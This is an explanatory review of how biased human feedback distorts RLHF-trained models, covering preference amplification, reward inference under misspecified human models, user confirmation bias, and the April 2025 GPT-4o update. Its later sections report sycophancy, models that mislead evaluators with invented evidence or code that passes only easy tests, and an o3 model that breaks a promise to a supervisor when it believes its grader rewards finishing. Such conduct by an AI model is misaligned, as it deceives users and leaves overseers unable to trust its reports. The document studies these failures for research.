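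| Annotators who prefer the answer | Its odds grow by a factor of | Final share, if the original model gave it 50% of the time | Final share, if the original model gave it 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 2.7 | 73% | 23% |
| 60% | 7.6 | 88% | 46% |
| 75% | 243 | 99.6% | 96% |

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) derives the same rule and concludes that RLHF vastly over-represents the majority's preference. If people slightly prefer one of two synonyms, a model trained with a weak enough penalty will use that word nearly every time, even though neither choice is wrong. The same rule applies when a model learns to flatter people because they approve of it.

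A stronger penalty weakens the effect. At τ = 1, a model that started at 50% ends at 75%, which matches the annotators. But a model that started at 10% ends at only 25%, because the penalty also keeps it close to the original model. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) shows that this distortion comes from penalizing distance from the original model, so measuring that distance differently doesn't remove it.

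According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), annotators also tend to favour answers that the original model was already likely to give, even among equally correct answers. A perfectly estimated reward model keeps this bias, and more preference data doesn't remove it. The paper also found that fine-tuned models do not always lose variety, and some end up more varied than their target. The factor of 243 is therefore what the training objective favours, and a real training run may produce a much smaller one.

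### Why a different β doesn't help

A developer who suspects that the annotators are unreliable might lower β for everyone, but this makes the bias worse. Under the formula, a 75% preference from less reliable people implies a larger difference in quality. The confident answer's fitted lead is ln 3 divided by β, which is 2.2 points at β = 0.5 and 0.22 at β = 5. With τ still at 0.2, that answer's odds grow by a factor of 59,049 in the first case and 3 in the second. Raising β weakens the bias, but it weakens every sound preference just as much.

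Unlike a fixed β, a β that varies between judgements, as in another experiment by Horter and colleagues, can reverse the order because it gives some judgements less weight than others.

Setting β too high causes a separate problem when there is little data. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* found that overestimating β is particularly harmful. Suppose a learner has to infer from a single choice which of two answers is better, given that the gap between them is exactly one point. If it assumes β = 1, the odds that the chosen answer is better are 2.7 to 1. If it assumes β = 5, they are 148 to 1, so one mistaken click can leave it almost certain of the wrong answer.

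### When the learner has the wrong model of people

The choice formula is a theory of how people's wishes produce their choices, and learners also need such a theory to interpret demonstrations. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a student who expects a paper to take two weeks, starts a month early and still misses the deadline. A learner that assumes only random error can't determine whether she underestimated the work, or overestimated it and wanted to finish even later. A learner that assumes she overvalues short-term pleasures might infer that she enjoys long nights of writing. It could then delete her draft so that she can write it again.

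In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) used simulated people to measure the harm from such mistakes. Some were short-sighted, some overestimated their control over chance events, and others were too optimistic or too averse to losses. Learning systems tried to infer each person's goals from their behaviour. When a system treated a systematic bias as random error, it could do worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its initial guess.

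In one example, a person walks to a nearby reward because she doesn't look far enough ahead to notice a larger one farther away. A learner that assumes her errors are random concludes that she values the near reward almost as much as the far one. In many cases, the learner did better when it assumed the right type of bias, even if it got the strength wrong.

A learner that understands a person's bias can even learn more from biased behaviour than from rational behaviour. Chan and colleagues simulated a driver with four possible goals, which differed in how much she valued speed. When she planned seven steps ahead, she merged between two other cars whatever her goal, so a learner could infer almost nothing about her goal from her driving. When she planned only three, she overtook by going off the road if she valued speed enough, and merged otherwise. A learner that knew how short-sighted she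 was could then narrow the four goals to about two.

Random error can be informative for a similar reason. Someone who always picks coffee over tea reveals that she prefers coffee, but not by how much. If she instead picks coffee 73% of the time and the learner knows that her β is 1, it can infer that coffee is worth about one point more to her than tea.

The chatbot's developer could use the same approach. If confidence is worth two points to the annotators, a fitted lead of 1.1 points for the confident answer means that the hesitant answer is better by 0.9. This correction depends on knowing how much confidence is worth to them. If it is worth only one point, the confident answer is better by 0.1.

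### How wrong the model of people can be

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, ask whether a small error in a system's model of people can cause a large error in the goals the system infers. They measure the model's error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the model predicts people's behaviour perfectly and grows as its predictions get worse.

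Their worst case concerns tasks with continuous actions, such as steering. For any set of demonstrations, they construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the learner assumes, yet the learner infers goals whose squared error is more than half the largest possible. The construction changes the person's behaviour only at the precise actions in the data, as if she favoured turning the wheel by 12.3 degrees but not by 12.2. Real people are unlikely to be biased in this way.

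Under a further assumption, the error has a limit:

expected squared error in the goals ≤ (2/c) × divergence

If an assumption called strong log-concavity holds, halving the divergence halves the limit. The assumption is roughly that making an option more valuable never makes a person less likely to choose it. For example, someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla shouldn't switch to vanilla because the chocolate has improved. The number c is larger when behaviour indicates one set of goals more clearly. Hong and colleagues found a simple navigation task where the assumption fails, but in their simulations of short-sighted, misinformed and inexperienced people, errors stayed small when the model was nearly right.

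They also recorded ten people playing a game of landing a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate this play, then had a learner infer the pad's position from the program's play. The closer the learner's assumptions came to the imitated play, the more accurately it located the pad.

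This result is compatible with the larger failures that Chan and colleagues found, because mistaking a systematic bias for random error often produces a large divergence. If a developer expects 65% of annotators to pick the right answer and 60% do, the divergence is about 0.005. If the developer expects 75% and only 25% do, it is 0.55, about a hundred times as much, and the limit is very loose.

It also covers only the inferred goals, not what a system does with them. Hong and colleagues note that some environments amplify small errors in the goals, and RLHF can do so too. With τ at 0.2, an error of 0.2 points in a score changes an answer's odds by a factor of 2.7.

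### Why behaviour can't separate bias from preference

Hong and colleagues assume that one set of goals explains the behaviour best. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that without such an assumption, behaviour does not determine what a person wants. The paper describes a person by a *reward*, which is what she wants, and a *planner*, which turns what she wants into actions and contains all her biases. Any behaviour is compatible with any reward, because a planner could ignore the reward and simply produce the observed behaviour.

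The annotators who chose the confident answer 75% of the time could fit any of these descriptions:

- They want accurate answers and mistake confidence for accuracy.
- They like confident answers and usually choose what they like.
- They like hesitant answers and usually choose what they dislike.

The last description seems absurd, but preferring simple explanations does little to exclude it. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Adding two minus signs to a program for a person who competently pursues what they want turns it into a program for a person who wants the opposite and pursues it perversely. The two programs are almost equally simple and predict the same behaviour.

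Other useless explanations are simple too, such as the theory that people want to do exactly what they do. A realistic account probably needs a longer program, because it has to specify every bias. For instance, an irrelevant number can change how much people will pay for something, and a full account would have to explain why this effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a realistic account needs a longer program but don't prove it, and their results assume a reasonable choice of programming language. But the minus signs are enough to show that simplicity can't distinguish a goal from its opposite.

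They conclude that a learner needs *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about people's wants or rationality that don't come from observing their behaviour. People make such assumptions about each other all the time. Asking annotators what they want helps only if the learner assumes that their replies are mostly sincere and well informed, because the replies are also behaviour.

### Learning the bias from data

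Shah and colleagues tested whether a few such assumptions would let a learner discover an unknown bias. They simulated 12 people moving through mazes to collect rewards. One planned perfectly and five had a bias, such as short-sightedness or overconfidence. The other six were copies of these that also made random errors. The learner was a neural network that imitated a person's planning and assumed a person plans the same way in similar mazes.

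In one version, the learner was also given the person's goals in 7,000 of 8,000 mazes. In another, it was given none of the goals and started by assuming that people plan almost perfectly. The researchers compared both with learners that used a fixed model of how people plan. Each figure below is the average share of the available reward that a perfect planner would collect by pursuing the inferred goals.

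| Learner | People without random errors | People with random errors |
|---|---|---|
| Network, assumes perfect planning | 87% | 47% |
| Network, assumes random error only | 75% | 85% |
| Network, learns the bias and knows some goals | 87% | 92% |
| Network, learns the bias and knows no goals | 87% | 86% |
| Exact calculation, assumes nearly perfect planning | 96% | 48% |

Both networks that learned the bias did well with both groups, while each fixed assumption failed with one group. The network that was given no goals collected only 3% of the reward when it didn't start from the assumption of almost perfect planning. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument predicts this failure, because the network then had no information about whether people were seeking rewards or avoiding them.

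Shah and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the benefit of learning the bias was small compared with the accuracy lost by using a network. They based this on results for the person who planned perfectly, where the exact calculation reached 98% and the networks that learned the bias reached less than 90%. The table supports their conclusion for people who made no random errors, but the exact calculation did far worse for people who did. They didn't test an exact calculation that allowed for more random error, which might have beaten every network.

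The mazes also make systematic bias look less harmful than it may be elsewhere. Biased people usually still reached the best reward, so a learner that wrongly treated them as perfect could still infer the reward's location. Annotators who prefer a wrong answer don't reveal the right one in this way.

### A user who sees what they expect

Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, study a bias in how people perceive the results of their choices. A user repeatedly chooses among several options, such as news feeds, and each choice succeeds or fails. Before each choice, the user draws a plausible success rate for each option from their current beliefs and picks the option with the highest draw, a method called Thompson sampling. The user reasons correctly from what they perceive, but may perceive a failure as a success. An AI system sees only the choices and tries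 to infer whether the user is biased.

The researchers define confirmation bias by two conditions. Let m be the success rate the user expects from an option, and count a success as 1 and a failure as 0.

1. When the result r is worse than expected, the user perceives it on average as at least r + γ(m − r), where γ is above 0 and at most 1. Disappointing results look better than they were.
2. The user always recognises a success, but recognises a failure with a probability of at most C(1 − m)ᵖ, where C is above 0 and p is above 1. The more confident the user is, the fewer failures they notice.

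If C = 1 and p = 2, a user who starts with an expected success rate of two thirds notices at most one failure in nine. After ten perceived successes in a row, they expect a rate of 92% and notice at most 0.6% of failures.

Biechy and colleagues prove that such a user can stay with a worse option forever. Each perceived success makes the user less likely to notice the next failure and less likely to try anything else. Both probabilities shrink fast enough that their sums over all future rounds are finite, so there is a positive probability that neither event ever happens. The proof assumes that the user initially doubts that any other option succeeds nearly every time. An unbiased user with the same initial beliefs makes fewer and fewer bad choices, while the biased user's expected losses grow in proportion to time.

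In a simulation with four options, users initially expected a 67% success rate from one option and 25% from each of the others. The first option actually succeeded 50% of the time, while one of the others succeeded 80% of the time. In 1,824 of 4,000 runs, the biased user became stuck with the 50% option. After 1,000 rounds, biased users had lost an average of 17 times as much as unbiased ones. The users' initial expectations contributed to these figures.

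### A bias that choices can't reveal

The second theorem concerns a *static* bias, which doesn't depend on what the user expects. The user perceives a success as a success with probability u, and a failure as a success with probability v. An option with a true success rate of μ therefore seems to succeed at the rate

ν = uμ + v(1 − μ)

If u is 0.75 and v is 0.15, options that succeed 20%, 50%, 60% and 35% of the time seem to the biased user to succeed 27%, 45%, 51% and 36% of the time. An unbiased user whose options really succeed at the second set of rates perceives successes just as often. If both users start with the same beliefs, they update them in the same way and make each choice with the same probability, so no amount of observation can distinguish them. In simulations, statistical classifiers and a small language model all guessed correctly which user was which about half the time.

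The theorem assumes that the AI doesn't know the true success rates. An observer who saw the actual results could identify the biased user. Developers are sometimes in this position, for instance when they have an answer key for some of the items that annotators label.

A static bias that nobody can detect is not always harmful. If u is greater than v, the bias makes the options look more alike, but the best one still seems best. The order reverses if v is greater than u. It could also change if u and v differed between options, for example if users overlooked failures more often in confident answers. The paper doesn't treat that case, but the same proof would apply, and the users' choices would look exactly like an honest preference for the worse option.

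### The cost of testing a user

An AI system that can interfere with the outcomes of a user's choices can also detect a confirmation bias by making one option fail repeatedly and checking whether the user gives up on it. An unbiased user gives up, while a user with a strong confirmation bias keeps perceiving successes and keeps choosing the option. Biechy and colleagues prove that a finite run of forced failures can identify the bias from the user's next choice with any required accuracy, provided the user is already confident enough in the option or the bias is strong enough.

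They simulated one test that also forces the user to keep choosing the failing option, and another that leaves the choice free.

| Accuracy | Forced choice: rounds | Forced choice: failures for an unbiased user | Free choice: rounds | Free choice: failures for an unbiased user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 5.2 | 5.2 | 6.4 | 4.8 |
| 90% | 11.2 | 11.2 | 16.6 | 8.1 |
| 95% | 16.1 | 16.1 | 27.0 | 9.6 |

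The proof guarantees success at the last of these levels only after 260 rounds, far more than the simulated tests needed. However, the simulated bias was extreme. With C at 0.01, a user who expected a success rate of 83% would notice at most about one failure in 3,600. With C at 3, which allows a much weaker bias, the tests still reached 95% accuracy, in 18 and 34 rounds. With C at 4, the free-choice test didn't reach 95% within 600 rounds.

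The researchers acknowledge that even 16 failures in a row would be far too disruptive for real people, who could lose trust or leave. They say that systems should never fabricate results, and that tests should use consenting participants, low stakes and counter-evidence that people can verify. Even when a test finds a bias, it doesn't correct it.

If v is 0, forced failures reveal nothing about a static bias, because biased and unbiased users both perceive every forced failure correctly. If v is above 0, the two users perceive forced failures differently, but the paper doesn't establish which tests would identify the bias. The proof that watching alone fails covers only static biases, so it is unknown whether watching alone could identify a confirmation bias.

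Nobody has yet checked whether real users follow these definitions, but the researchers tested Qwen3-4B, a small language model, in the role of the user. Given a history of successes, it labeled up to 35% of failures as successes, and this share generally rose when the history set higher expectations. It labeled every real success correctly.

### From people to a model and back

*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) traced a small bias from people into a neural network and back to other people. Fifty people each saw 100 groups of 12 faces, each for half a second, and judged whether the faces in each group were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the groups were sadder, but people answered "more sad" 53% of the time. An image-classifying network trained on these 5,000 judgements labelled 65% of new groups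 "more sad".

To find out why the bias grew, they trained the network on other sets of labels.

| Labels | Share of labels that were correct | Excess of "more sad" in the labels | Excess of "more sad" in the network's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct labels | 100% | 0 points | 1 point |
| Correct labels with a small bias added | 97% | 3 points | 3 points |
| People's judgements | 63% | 3 points | 15 points |
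| Random labels with a small bias added | 50% | 3 points | 50 points |

Random labels contain no information about the faces, so the network does best by answering "more sad" every time, which matches 53% of the labels. With accurate labels it can do much better by using the faces, and the small bias stays small. Noise can therefore do harm when the data also contain a bias. It would average out if many people judged each group of faces, but here each group had a single label, and the noise hid the information that could have outweighed the bias. As in RLHF, training favoured giving the more likely answer every time over giving it in proportion to its share of the labels.

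Another 50 people then did the task with the network. On each trial they gave their own answer, saw the network's answer and could change theirs. Their initial answers on each trial grew more biased over time. They said "more sad" 50% of the time before they started working with the network, 51% in the first block of trials with it and 61% in the last. When people instead saw answers from other people who had learned from the original judgements, their bias didn't grow significantly.

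The network had more influence partly because its answers were more biased and partly because people knew it was an AI. When the researchers described the network as another person, the share of "more sad" answers rose only to 55% by the last block. The share rose to about the same level when people saw human answers described as an AI's. Glickman and Sharot point out that learning from a machine can be rational for people who believe it is better at the task.

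In a second experiment, 120 people estimated what percentage of dots were moving right. One algorithm overestimated by about 25 points. After working with it for 30 trials, people overestimated by 2.7 points, compared with 0.6 beforehand, so they adopted only a small part of its bias. In a follow-up with more trials, the average shift was 5 points. An accurate algorithm reduced people's average error from 15.0 points to 13.5. People thought the accurate algorithm had influenced them more than the biased one, but the two effects were equally strong.

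The researchers also tested Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. When they asked it for pictures of a financial manager, 85% of the results showed white men. Participants were asked which of six faces was most likely to be a financial manager. They chose a white man 32% of the time before seeing the pictures and 38% of the time afterwards. A control group that looked at abstract patterns showed no such increase.

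These experiments followed the feedback loop only once, from people to a model and then to other people. The researchers didn't train a second network on the judgements of people who had worked with the first, and they don't know how long the effect on people lasts. But annotators who use AI tools could bring a model's bias into the next set of labels even if they never see its suggestions for the items they label, because people's own first answers changed in the experiments.

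## What biased feedback does to the credibility of a model

Developers often train a chatbot on people's judgements and then ask similar people how good it has become. This is *circular evaluation*. If both groups share a bias, the model's score can rise while the model gets worse.

The credibility of a model's reported quality depends on how the developer measured it. People decide whether to believe the model itself based on what they notice when they use it, and they notice a confident tone sooner than a false claim. They may therefore trust a model too much or too little.

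### When approval rises and accuracy falls

Suppose a developer trains a chatbot on judges' approval. It learns to write more persuasively, but it also gets more facts wrong.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that are right | 70% | 60% |
| Right answers that judges approve | 80% | 95% |
| Wrong answers that judges approve | 30% | 70% |
| All answers that judges approve | 65% | 85% |
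| Approved answers that are right | 86% | 67% |

The developer reports a gain of 20 points, although accuracy has fallen by 10. Testing the chatbot on new questions wouldn't expose the problem, and neither would hiring new judges who are just as easily persuaded.

A careful developer might try to correct the score for the judges' mistakes:

accuracy = (approval − w) / (c − w)

In this formula, c is the share of right answers that judges approve, and w is the share of wrong answers they approve. The formula gives the true accuracy of 60% with the values from after training, but 110% with the values from before training. Since accuracy can't exceed 100%, the developer can at least tell that something has changed. If approval had risen only to 75%, the old values would have given a believable 90%. The developer therefore has to measure the judges' mistakes again after each round of training,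 which requires some questions with known answers.

### Sycophancy

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, for instance by confirming a mistaken calculation. Judges who reward agreement can train a model to do this.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found sycophancy in five AI assistants across four kinds of writing task. In existing preference data, people were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's views. Both people and reward models sometimes chose a convincing sycophantic answer over a correct one. Sharma and colleagues concluded that human preferences were probably part of the cause.

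*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) works out when such preferences make a model more sycophantic. With gentle training, the model agrees with false beliefs more often if the reward model scores agreement higher on average than correction. With more aggressive training, the average can predict the wrong effect, because the highest-scoring answers matter most.

Suppose a model agrees with a user's false claim half the time. Every correction scores 1. Agreeing answers score 0, except for one in 20 that is charming enough to score 3, so they average 0.15. With a penalty strength τ of 1, training reduces agreement from 50% to 42%. With τ at 0.5, it raises agreement to 74%, because the few charming answers outweigh all the others.

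Shapira and colleagues found in their experiments that reward models commonly favoured agreement over correction, and that this changed the model's behaviour in every set-up they tried. They propose subtracting a penalty for agreement from the reward, just large enough to stop training from increasing sycophancy. Any sycophancy already in the original model would remain.

The preference data are more mixed. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Preference Data to Personalization* that agreement is often appropriate, since users are often right. They used a language model to grade how agreeable the answers were in three datasets. HH-RLHF comes from crowdworkers playing the role of users, Chatbot Arena from real users, and Community Alignment from annotators in five countries.

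| Compared with the alternative, the preferred answer was | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| More agreeable | 35.5% | 28.4% | 15.8% |
| Equally agreeable | 39.6% | 51.8% | 69.8% |
| Less agreeable | 24.9% | 19.8% | 14.3% |

The preference for agreement was often strongest where agreement was appropriate. For valid factual claims, the gap between "more" and "less" was about 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. One exception was the 23-point gap in Chatbot Arena when users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, compared with 3 points in HH-RLHF and −2 in Community Alignment.

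Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that these results weaken the simple explanation that annotators teach models to flatter. But a weak preference in the data can become a strong one in the model. Chatbot Arena users preferred the more agreeable answer in 59% of the comparisons that weren't ties. If a reward model learned to reward agreement itself, training with τ at 0.2 would multiply the odds of the agreeable answer by about six. The researchers didn't train models on these datasets, so they can't say whether this happens.

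They found other sources of sycophancy. When they asked a language model to write grading criteria for "supportiveness", its criteria rewarded answers that "validate their views". A small model trained on criteria for 20 such values agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time, compared with 36.9% when the criteria favoured the opposite values. They had picked those 20 values as likely to encourage sycophancy, and 20 randomly chosen values had effects in both directions.

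Sycophancy can also increase after training. Across 14 models, placing a short profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by seven points on average. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. The users were invented, so these figures don't show how often real users encounter this problem.

### Wrong answers that people accept

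*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether RLHF makes a model's errors harder to catch. In one task, models chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for their choice. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes per question to decide which answer was right, with the story in front of them. In the other task, models wrote programs. Ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests.

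For the questions about stories, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on people's evaluations of arguments in the same task and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. For programs, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests, because evaluators in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers accepted, before → after | Judgements that were mistaken, before → after |
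|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, same-task evaluations | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Stories, general preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

True accuracy barely improved in any of the three cases. In the first, evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. Evaluators used the full three minutes on stories and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original's (558 seconds against 540), so they hadn't become lazier.

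After training, the model defended wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence. Its faulty programs were harder to read, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, which these programs often passed. When Wen and colleagues instead trained models on whether their answers were actually correct, accuracy improved, and the models' wrong answers misled people far less often.

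Other researchers dispute how much the experiment shows about ordinary RLHF. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found that it cut the stories from about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) to fewer than 500 during training. They estimate that this left 86–88% of the questions unanswerable. The reward models received none of the story text, so they could score an argument only on how convincing it sounded.

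Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with general preferences. They gave the full story to both the model and the reward model, and switched to a newer model that reasoned before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed near 50%, the level of guessing. Wen and colleagues told Chandna's group that the limited information was deliberate, because real evaluators can't check everything either.

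The original experiment therefore shows what can happen when neither a model nor its judge can check the facts, and is weak evidence about RLHF when both can. But Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human evaluation, so nobody knows whether people would have accepted more of the 28% of answers that were still wrong. They also didn't rerun the programming experiment, where a less serious flaw in the code cut short about a third of the problem descriptions.

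### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that users' ratings probably made the sycophancy worse because they sometimes favour agreeable answers. This was an early assessment, and OpenAI published no experiment that separated the effects of the changes.

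Before the release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI judged such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback it had just added to training, so the trial was poorly suited to detecting a model that had learned to please people. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. It went ahead because of the users' response, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

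OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy, let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when user trials look good, and give more weight to expert testers. It also planned to let some users opt in to testing models early. These volunteers could notice problems that a thumbs-up doesn't record, though they may not be typical users.

### Models that side with their grader

A model may also learn to work out which outputs its *grader*, the process that scores them, will reward. If the grader rewards honesty, such a model behaves like one that is honest because its developers want it to be. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) distinguished the two by changing what a model believed about its grader.

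Copies of a model were trained on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy learned from them that OpenAI's grader rewards finishing a task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. Another copy learned the reverse. The documents covered only what the grader rewarded and what the leadership wanted, so the model couldn't imitate an AI described in them.

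Each copy then had to promise a supervisor never to use a file-editing tool it needed to finish a coding task. The researchers tested an early and a late version of o3, an OpenAI model, from a training run without safety training. The table shows how often each version broke its promise.

| Version of o3 | Believed the grader rewards finishing | Believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
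| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version mostly followed the grader's supposed preference, whichever side the leadership was on. A test of coding style gave similar results. Over the course of training, the model increasingly followed the grader's supposed preferences, such as which quotation marks to use, over those of users or OpenAI's leadership. When the documents instead described a disagreement between users and the leadership, the model's choices changed comparatively little.

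The evidence comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks. Training on the documents may have changed the models in other ways, and the method needed a lot of adjusting, so a negative result on another model would be hard to interpret. To check the method, Højmark and colleagues applied it to models they had trained to please a particular party. It usually identified the right party, but on three of four tests its results suggested that a model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader.

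Graders in this kind of training are often programs, so the study doesn't show what biased people in particular teach a model. Its results do suggest that even a perfect judge may not be enough to make a model credible. If a model is honest only when it expects a grader to reward honesty, its score on an honesty test is a poor guide to how honest it is elsewhere.

### Whether giving feedback changes trust

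Most people never see a model's test results, so their trust in it depends largely on how it comes across. Training on approval may make a model sound more trustworthy than it is. Hosking and colleagues found that Llama 2, a model trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers people rated equally highly. They call this evidence preliminary, and they didn't compare the same model before and after RLHF.

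People who correct a system might come to trust it more because they helped to improve it, or less because they have seen its mistakes. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) reports three experiments on this. Participants reviewed the outputs of a system whose accuracy stayed at 80%. The researchers told some of them that the system was learning from their feedback, but it never changed.

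In the first experiment, 107 crowdworkers checked whether the system had found the human faces in photographs. Some only marked its output as right or wrong, while others also redrew the boxes around the faces. Those who redrew the boxes thought the system had changed more for the worse. Their trust in it and their estimates of its accuracy didn't differ significantly from the other group's, although the paper's abstract reports that feedback lowered both. An earlier study by the same researchers did find both effects, but the new experiment reuses some of that study's data, so it isn't independent confirmation.

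The other two experiments involved 144 crowdworkers and 94 students. The system sorted textbook passages into history and computer science and showed the five words that had most influenced its choice. Some participants could replace these words with ones they considered more relevant, though relevance is partly a matter of opinion. Giving feedback had no significant effect on trust or perceived accuracy.

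Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that correcting plain mistakes draws attention to a system's faults, whereas giving an opinion feels more like shaping the system. This is plausible, but the tasks also differed in other ways, such as only the text system explaining its choices. A single experiment that varied how subjective the feedback was would test the idea better.

A clearer result is that people misjudged how the systems were changing, whether or not they gave feedback. They thought the face detector was getting worse and the text classifier was getting better, though both stayed at 80%. Users who say a chatbot has improved since last month may be making the same mistake.

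Willingness to use a system isn't a reliable sign of its accuracy either. Honeycutt and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Dietvorst and colleagues in which people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify it even slightly. Giving users some control over a model could therefore make it more popular without making it more accurate.

### Checks that don't rely on approval

The most direct check is to compare the model's answers with known correct ones. In the example of the persuasive chatbot, a developer who checked 200 answers from before training and 200 from after would probably notice the fall in accuracy from 70% to 60%, since the difference is about twice its standard error. For code and mathematics, a program can often check the answers. But the check has to cover what matters. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, the model learned to write programs that passed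 two easy tests but were not much more likely to pass the full set. Many requests, such as how to comfort a grieving friend, have no answer key.

A developer can instead use judges who don't share the weaknesses of the people who supplied the training data, such as experts or people with more time and better access to the evidence. For example, the answer key for the story questions came from three to five readers with no time limit. Language models can judge far more answers, but they may also reward agreement, as the criteria for "supportiveness" did.

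Separate judges are hardest to find when a model knows more than any available person. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) warns that such a model could confidently give answers it knows are wrong without human reviewers catching the errors. The paper proposes using AI systems to help with oversight, which raises the same question about those systems' credibility.

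A developer can sometimes judge a model's advice by waiting to see how it turns out. In its first statement on the GPT-4o update, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A user may give a thumbs-up to a chatbot that encourages him to quit his job, and a year later regret quitting. By then, the developer has probably replaced the model, and nobody can know how he would have fared if he had stayed. Developers can more easily measure whether users keep coming back, but that also measures approval.

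## Estimating how far to trust a source

A developer who can't remove poor judgements from the data can still give them less weight. If one annotator is right 90% of the time and another only 60%, their votes shouldn't count equally. Usually nobody knows these accuracy rates, so a learning system has to estimate them from how much the sources agree with one another or from what happens when it follows their advice.

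### Weights for known accuracies

When the accuracies are known, the best weights follow from the likelihood ratio. Take a yes-or-no question on which both answers are equally likely beforehand. If a source is right with probability p, her answer multiplies the odds in its favour by p/(1 − p), which is 9 for a source who is 90% accurate and 1.5 for one who is 60% accurate. If the sources err independently, their ratios multiply. Logarithms turn the multiplication into addition, so each vote gets the weight

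weight = ln(p / (1 − p))

A source who is 90% accurate has a weight of 2.20, and one who is 60% accurate has a weight of 0.41. If the first calls a comment abusive and two sources of the second kind call it acceptable, the odds are still 4 to 1 that it is abusive. A majority vote among these three is right 79% of the time, compared with 90% for the most accurate source alone. Six sources who are 60% accurate would have to agree to outweigh the one who is 90% accurate.

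A source who is right half the time has a weight of zero. One who is right 10% of the time has a weight of −2.20, so her vote counts in reverse. This is risky if she finds out and starts telling the truth.

People don't always weight sources by their accuracy, even when they know how accurate each one is. In *Disinformation elicits learning biases*, 204 people tried to find the better of two slot machines from the reports of three sources. They knew that one source always told the truth, one did so 75% of the time and one half the time. They learned more from the more credible sources, but they also learned from the one that was right half the time, whose reports were worthless. This last effect appeared in only one of the study's two experiments.

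### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

In 1979 Dawid and Skene published a method for combining doctors' diagnoses when nobody knows the correct one. It alternates between estimating the correct diagnoses and estimating how often each doctor is wrong. Gemalmaz and Yin used the same procedure, called expectation-maximisation, for political labels.

Suppose Ann, Ben and Cat each label the same 100 comments as abusive or acceptable. All three agree on 47 comments. Ann disagrees with the other two on 11, Ben on 21 and Cat on 21.

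1. Guess the true labels by majority vote.
2. Score each person against the guess. Ann matches it on 89 comments, and Ben and Cat on 79 each.
3. Guess again, using these scores as accuracies. Where Ann is alone, her odds of 89:11 compete with odds of 79:21 from each of the others, which leaves a 36% chance that she is right. Where Ben is alone, he and Cat cancel out, so Ann's label is 89% likely to be right.
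4. Score everyone again, with fractions of a point. Ann now earns 0.36 points for each of her 11 lone votes, and Ben and Cat each earn 0.64 for opposing her. Ann's estimated accuracy falls to 88% and theirs to 75%.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the numbers stop changing.

| Who disagreed | Comments | Chance that Ann is right, first guess | Second guess | Final guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 47 | 100% | 99% | 99% |
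| Ben | 21 | 100% | 89% | 95% |
| Cat | 21 | 100% | 89% | 95% |
| Ann | 11 | 0% | 36% | 78% |

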